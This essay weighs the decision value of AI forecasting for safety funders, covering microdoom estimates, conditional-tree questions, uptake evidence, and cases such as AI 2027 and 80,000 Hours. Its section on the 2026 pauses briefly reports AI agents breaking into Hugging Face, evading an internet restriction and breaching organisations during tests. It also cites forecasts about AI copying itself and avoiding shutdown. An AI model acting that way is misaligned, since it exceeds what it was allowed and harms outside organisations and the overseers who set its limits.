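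The essay *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* gives a reason for the preference. Forecasters are good at answering questions and testing hypotheses, but somebody first has to decide which questions are worth asking. The essay calls it a category error to expect forecasting to do that, and points to *AI 2027* as an alternative.

The calculations for agendas S and L partly support this. Perfect information about when AI will arrive was worth 2.5 microdooms to the funder at even odds, but that maximum assumes the funder can choose only S or L. If a new analysis led researchers to design an agenda that averted 10 microdooms whenever AI arrived, the funder would gain 3.5. The analysts would have to share the credit with the researchers, and most analyses won't lead to anything so useful. A framework is also harder to grade than a probability, so people can go on believing a misleading one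 for years.

In a podcast about their disagreement, Gooen and Lifland attribute part of it to the unclear boundaries of "forecasting". Gooen agrees that at least 95% of Manifold and much of Metaculus is useless, but he compares the rest to accounting, which rarely leads to one large decision but still improves an organisation's direction. He also thinks it is unfair to compare forecasting grants with AI safety grants, because AI safety has had longer to mature. Lifland replied that Tetlock had been studying forecasting for a long time, while AI safety had received very little effort until the mid-to-late 2010s.

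A crowd forecast can still be worth making if it costs almost nothing. The organiser of a yearly survey of AI predictions spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and guessed that helpers had spent another 20 to 60. At the running example's $400,000 per person-year, that time cost at most about $16,000, which would buy less than 0.01 microdooms if spent on technical research. The survey shows whether AI is progressing faster than people expected and who predicted it best, but it isn't meant to inform important decisions directly. The organiser thought it was borderline whether even this small effort was worthwhile.

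### Probabilities without reasons

Some critics would pay forecasters mainly for their reasoning. In 2024 a co-founder of FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, argued that forecasters' facts, arguments and models are often worth more than their final probabilities, and that most of this material gets lost. For example, Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had asked 50 superforecasters where COVID-19 came from. Its report listed the kinds of evidence they used, such as base rates and the views of intelligence agencies, but not the evidence itself, so readers who disagreed with the result could not check what it was based on.

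He blames the incentives. A tournament needs dozens of questions to identify the best forecasters statistically, so nobody can spend long on any one of them. He once spent half a day on a single question about a United States Supreme Court case and was still improving his models when he stopped. But a tournament entrant with 30 to 50 questions does better by getting each answer roughly right and moving on. When he shows senior people a forecaster's record, they often ask how they are supposed to use it. His company sells forecasts with reasons attached, so he has a commercial interest in this argument.

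Forecasters' reasons can change what a funder should do even when their probabilities stay the same. Two independent forecasts of "late", each right 60% of the time, were enough to move the funder at even odds from S to L. If the second forecaster only repeated the first one's evidence, the funder should stay with S. The funder would lose a full microdoom by keeping S in the first case, and 0.2 by switching to L in the second. The funder can't tell the two cases apart without knowing what evidence each forecaster used.

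A commenter objected that forecasts that give only a number are useful for weather and elections, and for showing what people believe or where they disagree. That seems right about the weather, since people know how rain would affect them and can check the forecaster's record within days. A funder who hears that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 has no such record, and the number doesn't show which safety work would help.

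Forecasts that give only a probability may also be getting cheaper. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that some developers claim large profits from AI systems on prediction markets and the stock market, and its author believes them. Private claims of trading profits are weak evidence, and even real profits wouldn't show that the systems can predict events decades away. But if an AI system can answer ordinary short-term questions about as well as a crowd, a philanthropist gains little by paying for the crowd's answers, and the harder job is choosing which questions to ask.

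### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a systematic way of choosing forecasting questions. A conditional tree starts from an "ultimate question" about the distant future and links it to earlier events that would make the outcome more or less likely. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the population below 5,000.

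Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability of extinction. They then looked for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030 and would change their extinction estimate as much as possible. They repeated this for later dates. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

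Staff turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the outcome. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Based partly on these answers, the researchers chose a shorter list, which the same forecasters studied for about 20 minutes per question. After a follow-up survey, the researchers could compare 13 of the new questions with 10 popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold.

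#### The measure

They scored each question by its informativeness, meaning how far the answer was expected to move a forecaster's belief about extinction. (They call this "value of information", but not in the decision-theory sense.) The score uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measured the loss from a badly split budget earlier. For a belief that moves from *p* to *q*, it is

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

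If the event has probability *c*, and the forecaster's probability of extinction would become *q*₁ if it happened and *q*₀ if it didn't, the informativeness of the question is

*c* × *D*(*q*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*q*₀, *p*).

A question gets the highest possible score if its answer would settle the matter completely. That maximum is −*p* ln(*p*) − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is small for anyone who is already almost certain. The researchers therefore divided each forecaster's score by that forecaster's maximum.

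Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance, and would raise this to 5% if a certain event happened. The event has a 10% chance. The two possible beliefs, weighted by their chances, must average 1%, so if the event doesn't happen the probability falls to about 0.56%. The divergence is 0.0413 for "yes" and 0.0012 for "no", which gives an expected value of 0.1 × 0.0413 + 0.9 × 0.0012, or about 0.0052. The maximum for a 1% belief is 0.0560, so the question's score is about 9.3% of the maximum. Roughly four fifths of that score comes from the case in which the event happens.

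#### Results

No question averaged as high as 9.3% among the superforecasters. The highest-scoring question, at 6.3%, was whether AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050, followed by a global response that experts judged ineffective. Among questions resolving by 2030, the highest score was 3.6%, for whether AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from things such as their money, voting or the internet. Two popular questions, about AI-made films and language models playing chess, scored 0.00%.

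Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = .025). Among those resolving later, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .10). Nine of the 13 new questions scored above all ten popular ones. McCaslin and colleagues point out that this is unsurprising, because people who write and choose questions on platforms aren't trying to learn about extinction.

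The averages depend heavily on a few people. One of the eight superforecasters gave the question about lost access to money and voting a 0.5% chance of resolving "yes", but said that a "yes" would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Under the formula, those answers score 25% of the maximum. The other seven forecasters must have averaged only about 0.5% of the maximum on that question. Leaving out that answer would lower the average for the new 2030 questions by about a third, though the new questions would still be several times as informative as the popular ones.

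A question's score also depends on whose beliefs it is supposed to change. On average, the superforecasters gave extinction a 0.25% probability, while 11 worried experts gave it 17%. The experts' highest-scoring question was whether the world would still lack an aligned artificial general intelligence in 2070. It scored 14.7% of the maximum with them and 0.4% with the superforecasters. Only the superforecasters rated the full set of popular questions, so the ninefold result applies to a few people who already doubted the danger.

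At first, the forecasters often contradicted themselves, giving answers that implied extinction and the event together were more likely than extinction alone. Their beliefs also changed between surveys. In less than a year, one forecaster's probability of extinction rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%. Nobody yet knows whether people can accurately predict how an event in 2030 would change their minds, but the researchers could survey the forecasters again once the questions begin to resolve.

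The method takes a lot of work. The 24 interviews and the superforecasters' first two rounds would have taken participants only about 70 hours at the planned pace, but the staff also had to draft, review and revise 75 detailed questions. The experts were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview and perhaps using language models for some of the work. The quick first round may also have missed good questions. The researchers picked one question at random from the bottom half of that round, and the experts later rated it second among those resolving by 2030.

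The interviews at least recover some of the reasoning that a probability alone leaves out. A forecaster who says which event would raise their estimate from 1% to 5% reveals part of the model behind it. The forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that conditional forecasts could also make vague models easier to inspect.

### Informative answers that change no decision

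The answer to a forecasting question can change what people believe without changing what they should do. Events in the tree therefore don't have to matter for policy in proportion to how likely they are and how strongly they bear on the outcome, although McCaslin and colleagues suggest that they must.

Suppose the technical research in the running example addresses extinction, and the funder is considering the question that scored 9.3%. Spending the $10 million on research would avert about 0.6 microdooms if the answer were "no" and 5.4 if it were "yes". If the best alternative use of the money is worth 0.3 microdooms, the funder should choose research whatever the answer, so learning it gains nothing. If the alternative is worth 1.1, research is better only if the answer is "yes", and learning the answer before deciding is worth about 0.43 microdooms, although the question's informativeness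 score is still 9.3%.

Ranking questions by their informativeness about when AI will arrive can even put a useless one first. The table shows two invented questions for the funder at even odds between S and L. This funder should switch to L if the probability of early AI falls below 38.5%.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Early AI after "yes" | Early AI after "no" | Share of maximum informativeness | Gain in microdooms |
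|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI do most coding work by the end of next year? | 20% | 90% | 40% | 12.9% | 0 |
| Will leading companies report that progress has stalled? | 10% | 10% | 54% | 5.8% | 0.37 |

The coding question is more than twice as informative as the question about stalled progress, but the funder would choose S whichever way it is answered. The answer to the question about stalled progress will probably support the current plan too. That question is valuable because there is a 10% chance that the answer is "yes", in which case switching to L would avert 3.7 more microdooms.

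These gains also assume that the funder can wait for the answer. A question about 2030 may be useful as a warning sign if people decide in advance what they will do if the event happens. But for a grant due this year, a forecasting team can offer only a better estimate of the event's probability, which changes beliefs less than the answer would. In the table, a team studying stalled progress would have to raise its estimate of the chance of a "yes" from 10% to about 36% before the funder should switch.

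An event may also be informative about the risk without affecting it. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide for the company's customers, distinguishes forecasting what will happen if an event occurs from forecasting what will happen if someone chooses to bring it about. The conditional trees did not make this distinction. On average, the superforecasters thought extinction less likely if there was still no aligned general AI in 2070, perhaps because they took this to mean that nobody had built general AI at all. A funder would be wrong to conclude from this that alignment research is dangerous.

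Informativeness and decision value agree in one special case, the earlier model in which a funder splits a budget between agendas with logarithmic returns and equal stakes. Each agenda's best share is then the probability that it will be needed. The loss from using the wrong probability is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the expected gain from an answer equals its informativeness before dividing by the maximum. For a funder with $10 million, the answer about coding would be worth as much as about $940,000 of extra budget, and the answer about stalled progress about $410,000, which would reverse the ranking in the table.

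Extinction doesn't fit this case well. A funder who gave it a 1% chance and followed the rule would spend 1% of the budget on preventing it. That makes sense only if doubling that spending when extinction threatens is worth no more than doubling the other 99% when it doesn't. People who fund AI safety plainly think the stakes are unequal. They could still use conditional trees, but with an ultimate question whose possible answers they split their budget between, such as whether advanced AI will come early or which failure is most likely.

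### Choosing questions by the decisions they would change

The Swift Centre agrees with Abramovitch that forecasting has probably received too much money and that most of it went to the wrong things, platforms and research. It would still give core platforms such as Metaculus hundreds of thousands of dollars to keep going, because many useful questions would never attract enough traders on a commercial market. It thinks the greater opportunity is to start with decisions that institutions already have to make and work on them inside those institutions, which it says philanthropists never funded. This is the Swift Centre's own business, so it has an interest in the recommendation.

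A client who commissions a forecast probably already has a decision in mind, so the forecast is more likely to be used. But the client may not be trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe. When the Swift Centre mentioned its work for leading AI companies, one commenter thought helping them was probably harmful because it could speed up dangerous development. Another replied that companies need accurate views of how dangerous their models are. A funder should therefore ask what the client would do after each possible answer, and subtract microdooms for any action that would raise the risk.

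Funders could rank all proposed questions in this way. For each question, the forecasting team would list the decisions it might affect, who makes them and when. Each decision-maker would write down their current plan and what they would do after each plausible forecast. If the plan never changes, the question scores zero for that decision. Otherwise, the score is the expected gain from changing the plan, discounted for uptake and other sources as in the running example. Funders would then add up the scores for all the decisions, divide by the cost, and compare the result with technical research.

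The estimates would be rough, and decision-makers may not know how they would react. But the first step would eliminate many questions. A team could complete that step in an hour's conversation, before writing any detailed rules, and run the longer process of interviews and ratings only for decisions with enough money at stake.

A public question may be worth more than a forecast commissioned for one client, even if most of its readers never change their plans, because many people with different starting points can use it. The coding question is worth nothing to the funder at even odds. But if another funder starts with a 45% probability of early AI and interprets the evidence in the same way, a "no" would lower that probability to about 35%. They should then switch to L, so the answer is worth 0.34 microdooms to them.

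## Whether forecasts change decisions for the better

In the running example, the funder had a 40% chance of acting on a forecast that recommended a change of plan. That figure was invented, and halving it would halve the forecast's value. One way to check it is to look at decisions that people credit to forecasts. For each one, a funder needs to know what the decision was, what it would have been without the forecast, how much money or effort moved, and whether the change was an improvement.

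### A tournament and a call for benchmarks

Rosenberg describes one case of influence that outsiders can partly check. He says the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly inspired Open Philanthropy to fund new AI benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems).

In late 2023 Open Philanthropy publicly called for benchmarks to measure how close AI agents (language models connected to tools such as a web browser) were to doing consequential real-world work. It closed the call in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants.

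In the tournament, people who disagreed about AI's impact expected similar progress on existing benchmarks, and Open Philanthropy gives the figures in a footnote to the call. The most worried third of participants gave a median 7.5% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups expected the best AI system of 2030 to score about 87% on a well-known mathematics benchmark and about 89% on a general knowledge one. A follow-up project found that people did disagree about whether testers would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The worried group gave this a median probability of 28.3% and the sceptics gave it 1%, and the sceptics would become more concerned if testers reached that conclusion.

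It is much less clear what Open Philanthropy would have done without the tournament. The call gives several other reasons for funding benchmarks: language models had improved surprisingly fast, some experts expected agents to outperform professionals at nearly everything within 5 to 20 years, and almost no existing benchmark tested long, open-ended tasks. Its footnotes cite the tournament as one example of a wider problem. Rosenberg says the institute was told that it had played a role, which is plausible, but the other reasons supported the same decision.

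All the inputs in this calculation are invented. Suppose the tournament raised the chance of the call by 10 percentage points, and so moved $2.5 million in expectation, a tenth of the total. If benchmarks did 20% more good per dollar than whatever the funder would have bought instead, the gain was worth $500,000 of extra spending, or about 0.27 microdooms at the running example's rate for technical research. With a 50-point increase, the gain would be about 1.4 microdooms.

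The 20% could even be negative. Open Philanthropy considered whether better benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI and decided the benefits were larger. A critic later complained that at least two of the grants went to professors who were developing agents themselves, including $1,045,620 to Princeton for a software engineering benchmark. A good benchmark gives developers a target and everyone else a warning, so its net effect depends on whether the results make anyone more careful.

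In the call, the funder also excluded studies that forecast AI's effects, and listed the tournament as an example. One of the best-documented successes of forecasting was therefore helping to persuade a funder to pay for measurement rather than more forecasting.

### Timelines and career advice

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that helps people choose careers where they can do the most good. It announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put its new effort into the transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and do little or no research on careers in unrelated areas.

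Forecasts played a visible part in this decision. In the version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, 80,000 Hours listed its reasons for thinking AGI by 2030 was plausible, starting with the combined forecast on Metaculus, which had moved from the late 2050s in March 2022 to about 2030. The list also included Epoch's analysis of the limits on making AI systems larger and the views of people inside AI companies.

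But 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and many of its staff already thought it was the most important one to work on. It had also been discussing the change for more than a year. Its staff could see for themselves how quickly AI was improving, so they might have reached the same decision without Metaculus, perhaps somewhat later.

An earlier decision shows more clearly how timelines affect plans. 80,000 Hours paused its programme for finding candidates for employers in 2021, partly because early data suggested that advising people was more cost-effective. It restarted the programme in 2023. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it explains that transformative AI now seemed more likely to arrive soon, which favoured work that pays off quickly. A timelines forecast should influence this kind of reasoning. But the organisation also knew more candidates by then,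 and there were more jobs to fill, so the forecast was again only part of the reason. By mid-2025 the organisation had carried out 491 searches through the programme and knew of 24 placements in which the programme had made some difference.

The organisation spent about $10.4 million in 2024, employed the equivalent of about 37 full-time staff and contractors, and held 1,317 advising calls. The 2025 decision redirected only some of this. Advisers already prioritised people interested in AI risk, and the job board could keep listing other jobs at little cost. The podcast and the website needed bigger changes. If forecasts led the organisation to redirect a tenth of its budget, a share invented for illustration, that would be about $1 million a year. The careers of the people it advises may be worth more than that, but it is hard to tell how many of them chose differently.

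Critics disputed whether the change was an improvement. One, who works on AI full-time, thought that a central organisation should not commit to a single cause, and cited a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they would not have become involved without the movement's focus on their top cause. A staff member replied that organisations should act on what they believe, but granted that the move could be a mistake. Counting microdooms can't settle the dispute, because it includes the benefit of moving effort from global poverty to AI but leaves out the loss to global poverty, which matters to anyone who cares about both causes.

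After January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "AGI by 2030" on its page to "AGI within the next decade". It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but gives each a probability of less than half. Moving the expected date from the 2050s to about 2030 may well have affected what the organisation did, but moving it later by a few years did not change its strategy, so a more precise date would probably be worth little to it.

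### Millions of readers and no clear decision

*AI 2027* has reached far more people than any survey of forecasters. According to Rodriguez, an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, more than a million people read the scenario in its first few weeks, including the American vice president, JD Vance. An 80,000 Hours video about it had 5.1 million views by the time of the organisation's review.

Vance indicated in an interview that he had read the scenario, and he discussed whether the United States could pause AI development. Two people on LessWrong disagreed about what his answer showed. One thought the scenario had failed, because Vance treated a pause mainly as something that might help China win a race. The other thought it remarkable that a vice president had even raised the idea of pausing because AI might escape human control, since Washington had seen most new technologies as a contest with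 China for over a decade. Neither pointed to a decision that had changed. An official who reads a forecast and does nothing differently counts as a failure in an estimate of uptake.

The scenario may have had more effect on its other readers. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the first million readers became a technical safety researcher and stayed for five years. At the running example's 0.22 microdooms per person-year, those ten people would avert 11 microdooms, or 3.3 if 70% of their contribution would have happened anyway. This invented conversion rate is too low for an ordinary survey to detect, yet the result is three times what the $2 million technical team achieves. Popular forecasts could therefore be valuable even if no government acts on them, but crediting them with a particular number of careers would require asking the people concerned.

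The same group has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that recommends a policy. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified agreement to ban runaway growth in AI capabilities, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work. It will be easier to check whether governments adopt any part of this plan than whether *AI 2027* improved their judgement.

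### Did timelines move more money than any other research?

Habryka guessed that timelines forecasts had shifted more altruistic money than any other research. This is the largest claim of influence anyone has made for forecasting, but Habryka did not give amounts, name the funders or say what they would have funded instead.

It is hard to tell whether forecasts change funding decisions, mainly because forecasters and funders respond to the same events. If a powerful new model appears, forecasters predict AGI sooner and donors give more to AI safety, but the donors might have done so without reading any forecast. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes how quickly opinion can shift. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. Wiblin had recorded a video on why many experts expected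 AGI later than they had a year before, and by the time he published it, opinion was already moving back toward earlier dates.

Some people say a model changed their minds. In a discussion of an influential earlier model of AI timelines, one person recalled adjusting each input and arriving at a median of about 2030. A critic suspected that the person had started with an intuition and then chosen inputs to match it. The person replied that working with the model had shifted the intuition, though it was hard to be sure. Funders will have the same trouble telling whether forecasts changed how they spent their money, unless they wrote down their plans beforehand.

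The response to superforecasters' estimates of AI risk is evidence that funders don't act on forecasts much. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was a small fraction of what many safety funders believe, yet no visible cut in safety funding followed. A critic of Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme doubted that the estimate had changed how effective altruists spent their money.

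Funders had reasons to discount the low estimate. Superforecasters made it in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A defender of short timelines also pointed out that their forecasts of computing power had been very wrong and that their skill was in forecasting near-term politics. Even the low estimate may have been above the funders' decision threshold, in which case they were right not to change their decisions.

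But decision-makers seem selective about which forecasts they believe. In the same tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060 and subject experts in 2046, under a definition much like the one on Metaculus. When 80,000 Hours explained its new strategy, it listed the Metaculus forecast as support but left these out. The omission was defensible because the Metaculus forecast was newer and came from over 1,500 people, while only about 30 superforecasters had answered the tournament's question. Still, uptake depends on what decision-makers do when a forecast recommends a change. If they mostly use forecasts that support what they already wanted to do, their uptake is close to zero however often they cite them.

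### Experiments on officials

Controlled studies can show whether information changed a decision, but most of them test research findings rather than forecasts. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini (2021) ran two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, they told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

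The 10 points come from comparing informed mayors with others, so they already exclude municipalities that would have sent the letters anyway. If a third would have done so, for example, the information changed the decision in about 15% of the rest. Conditions for uptake were close to ideal, since the letters were cheap and simple and the evidence was strong. A funder who abandons a research agenda because of a forecast would be making a much bigger change on weaker evidence.

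*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) looked at 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to their communications with residents. The cities later adopted a tested change in 27% of cases, even though they had helped produce the evidence. The strength of the results did little to predict adoption. Adoption depended most on whether the trial had altered a letter or message that the city already sent, because staff could then keep the new version without setting up a separate process. A forecast may likewise have a better chance of being used if it feeds into a grant review or release decision that would happen anyway.

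Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How do policymakers update their beliefs?*, asked policymakers, practitioners and researchers to predict the effects of development programmes, showed them results, and asked again. People changed their beliefs more when the results were better than expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. Both habits reduce the value of forecasts, because a funder who discounts bad news will resist forecasts that give reason to drop a favoured project, and one who ignores uncertainty may switch projects because of a forecast too uncertain to justify the change.

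None of these experiments tested a forecast of AI risk. In the 2026 debate over funding, Vivalt, who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science studies, said she knew of no randomised trials of forecasting's impact but was working on one. She was sure that organisations that together spend more than $100 billion a year were interested in forecasts, but she thought the vast majority of interested organisations would do nothing substantial with them.

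### Forecasting inside companies and governments

Companies have had accurate internal forecasts without making much lasting use of them. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets in which employees of Google, Ford and a third, unnamed company bet on matters such as sales. The markets' forecasts had a mean squared error up to 25% lower than those of the companies' experts. Yet such markets remain uncommon in business. American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market for about ten years and closed it in 2020.

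This record suggests that better accuracy isn't enough to get forecasts used. It doesn't prove that managers ignored every forecast, since an organisation can act on forecasts for years and then close the market because of cost or internal politics. A participant in an earlier debate gave a simple explanation for the lack of uptake. If officials were told that there was a 26% chance that Vladimir Putin would lose power within two years, many would ask what his departure would mean for Ukraine or for the risk of nuclear war, and they couldn't work that out from the probability.

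Forecasts of AI risk may do better than this. Rosenberg finds leaders in AI unusually interested in using forecasts, partly because they are used to numbers and face so much uncertainty. His institute has also done research that Coefficient Giving commissioned to inform its grants. Funders should be more likely to use work they commissioned, though how much more likely is a guess.

### What prompted the pauses of 2026

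In 2026 two leading AI companies slowed some of their own work, the kind of decision that many forecasters hope to influence. In July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August it announced that it had paused part of its models' training for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until near the end of the month. It paused more work in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access.

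Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

Most of these decisions followed incidents, and none of the reported triggers was a forecast of when AGI would arrive. Capability measurements also played a part. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability in its safety framework, and it paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Saying that a danger can't be ruled out is a rough judgement of probability, so this decision rested on something like a forecast, though one about a model that already existed.

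Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer agrees in advance to take a step such as pausing training if its systems reach a certain level of capability. People with very different views about when that will happen can support the same commitment, since it takes effect only when a test shows that it has happened. These commitments reduce the need for timeline forecasts and increase the need for good tests.

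Forecasts may still affect where a company sets the threshold. Rosenberg says the institute's work on biological and cyber risks, and on the safeguards that would reduce them, has informed companies' policies. A critic replied that the policies were poor and that the companies would probably have acted the same without the institute. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the forecasts would deserve only part of the credit for a pause, alongside the test and the incident.

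A forecast could also help by persuading a company to fix a problem sooner. Suppose weak containment adds two microdooms of risk a month, and the company would otherwise fix it only after an incident six months later. A forecast that persuaded it to act at once would avert 12 microdooms. If the forecast had a 10% chance of persuading the company, the expected gain would be 1.2 microdooms, slightly more than the $2 million technical team averts. These figures are invented too, and the gain would be smaller if the company already knew about the weakness and had chosen to accept it.

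### When influence does harm

Acting on a forecast helps only if it leads to a better decision, and a forecast that powerful AI is close can encourage a race to build it. An estimate that persuades donors to hurry can also persuade governments and investors to hurry. Some readers took *AI 2027* as a warning about losing to China, which was not the intended message. In its defense, American officials thought in terms of competition with China long before it appeared, and the scenario ends badly for everyone if the race continues. Even so, a 1 in 3,000 chance that the scenario raised the risk by one percentage point would be enough to cancel the 3.3 microdooms credited to its readers' new careers.

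Forecasters can also lose credibility when a predicted date passes. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, corrected press reports about its revised timelines, explaining that it had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. The correction was reasonable, but readers can easily mistake a year in a title for a confident prediction. A critic of 80,000 Hours feared a similar loss of credibility, lasting for years, if AI stopped improving at an impressive but manageable level.

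A missed date would lower the uptake of later forecasts. If uptake fell from 20% to 15%, every later forecast to the same audience would lose a quarter of its value. But an organisation that says nothing also loses credibility if the danger arrives. Forecasters can limit the damage from a missed date by giving a range of dates and revising it openly, as 80,000 Hours did in the note on its page.

In 2025 three former employees of Epoch AI founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Epoch had received money from donors concerned about AI risk, and critics objected that its former researchers would now use what they had learned to speed up AI. The dispute was more about the researchers than their forecasts, and one commenter concluded that organisations should be more careful about whom they hire to do forecasting and evaluations.

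The founders argued that full automation could make people enormously better off, and Abramovitch defends his job at the company on safety grounds. Another commenter doubted that founding such a company could be the best way to do good, even for someone who shared the founders' views. The commenter also warned that the prospect of money can distort people's judgement without their noticing, but did not claim this had happened.

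The criticism has some merit, because understanding trends in AI helps people profit from them. But the founders might have started an AI company without ever working at Epoch, and technical safety researchers also leave to work on more capable systems. Suppose a research group has a 5% chance of producing a company that adds 100 microdooms of risk, and there is an 80% chance that the founders would have started it without the grant. A funder should then subtract 0.05 × 100 × 0.2, or one microdoom, from the value of the grant. That would be a serious deduction for a $2 million team, though a donor who thinks such companies make little difference to the risk would subtract almost nothing.

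### A range for uptake

The running example's 40% looks too high. The Brazilian experiment suggests that good information about a cheap policy changes roughly 10% to 15% of decisions, and American cities adopted 27% of the changes they had tested themselves. Most published AI forecasts have no particular user, concern a costlier choice and rest on weaker evidence. Even in the best public cases, it is doubtful that the decision would have been different without the forecast. An uptake of 1% to 10% is defensible for most published forecasts, and 10% to 30% is reasonable for a forecast that a decision-maker has commissioned for a specific choice. These ranges are judgements based on evidence from other fields.

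The table applies them to the forecast that is right 80% of the time, for the funder who has $10 million and is at even odds between agendas S and L. The chance that nobody else would have supplied the same information is still 50%.

| Kind of forecast | Uptake | Gain in microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| Published, with no particular decision in view | 1% to 10% | 0.006 to 0.06 |
| Commissioned for a specific decision | 10% to 30% | 0.06 to 0.18 |

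With uptake at 40%, the gain was 0.24. The group of funders who spent 1% of their budget on forecasts needed an uptake of about 11% to recover the cost. On these ranges, commissioned forecasts would usually recover their cost and published ones would narrowly fail to. Uptake could well exceed 30% when a decision-maker has promised in writing to act at a stated probability. A published forecast can make up for low uptake by reaching more people. If twenty such funders read it and each has a 5% chance of acting on it, the expected gain is the same as if one funder were certain to act.

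## Whether AI forecasts are accurate enough to act on

A decision-maker who acts on a bad forecast can do worse than one who ignores it. In the running example, a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive has to be right more than about 61.5% of the time before it is worth anything to the funder at even odds. Nobody can yet check whether any forecaster of that date is this accurate. But forecasters have a scored record on smaller questions about AI, such as benchmark results and the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

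### Forecasts of AI progress that have resolved

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved.

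| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

General caution about technology doesn't explain these errors, because the same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

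The four AI results are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they look, because faster progress in general would raise all four. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If they always rose and fell together, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, which would still be a bad miss, but closer to one mistake than to four.

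Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend. A funder who needs a benchmark forecast for next year should probably start by extending the current trend, which costs almost nothing.

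The institute's newer panel has made similar mistakes. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard coding benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three, so the jump was smaller than it looks in percentages.

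In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey had closed. That was still below the median forecast, but AI had made most of the expected progress with more than seven months left.

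If forecasters always erred in the same direction, users could correct for it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports two views on whether they should. Some specialists think people simply underestimated one connected trend between 2022 and 2026, and expect future errors to be more balanced. Others suspect that in AI, the usual method of starting from historical frequencies and adjusting a little does worse than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws (the regular improvement of AI models as developers use more computing power and data).

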